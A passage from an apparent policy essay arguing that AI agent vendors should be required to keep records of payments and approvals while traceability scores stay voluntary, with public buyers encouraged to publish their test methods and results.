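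The main weakness of this approach is that vendors with poor logs have little reason to take part. Most companies contacted for the AI Agent Index did not reply. Buyers also don't bear all the harm. In the invoice case, the supplier waits for its money but had no say in which agent the company bought. A job applicant rejected by an agent has even less influence. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues argue that better safety methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, which supports the case for obligations.

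These arguments support requiring records but leaving scores voluntary for now. A law can define a duty to record payments and approvals, keep the entries for a set period and give them to the people affected, and an inspector can check each part. A mandatory score needs a test that gives similar results when different testers apply it to the same product, and nobody has yet shown that a traceability test does this.

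Public buyers could help develop such a test by publishing their results. GSA's first draft let the government run its own benchmarks but treated the tests and methods as government data, with no obligation to disclose them. Agencies could instead publish the method, the scores and the product versions, and keep only the planted faults secret. Small buyers could then use results they could not afford to produce, and other testers could check whether they got the same scores.
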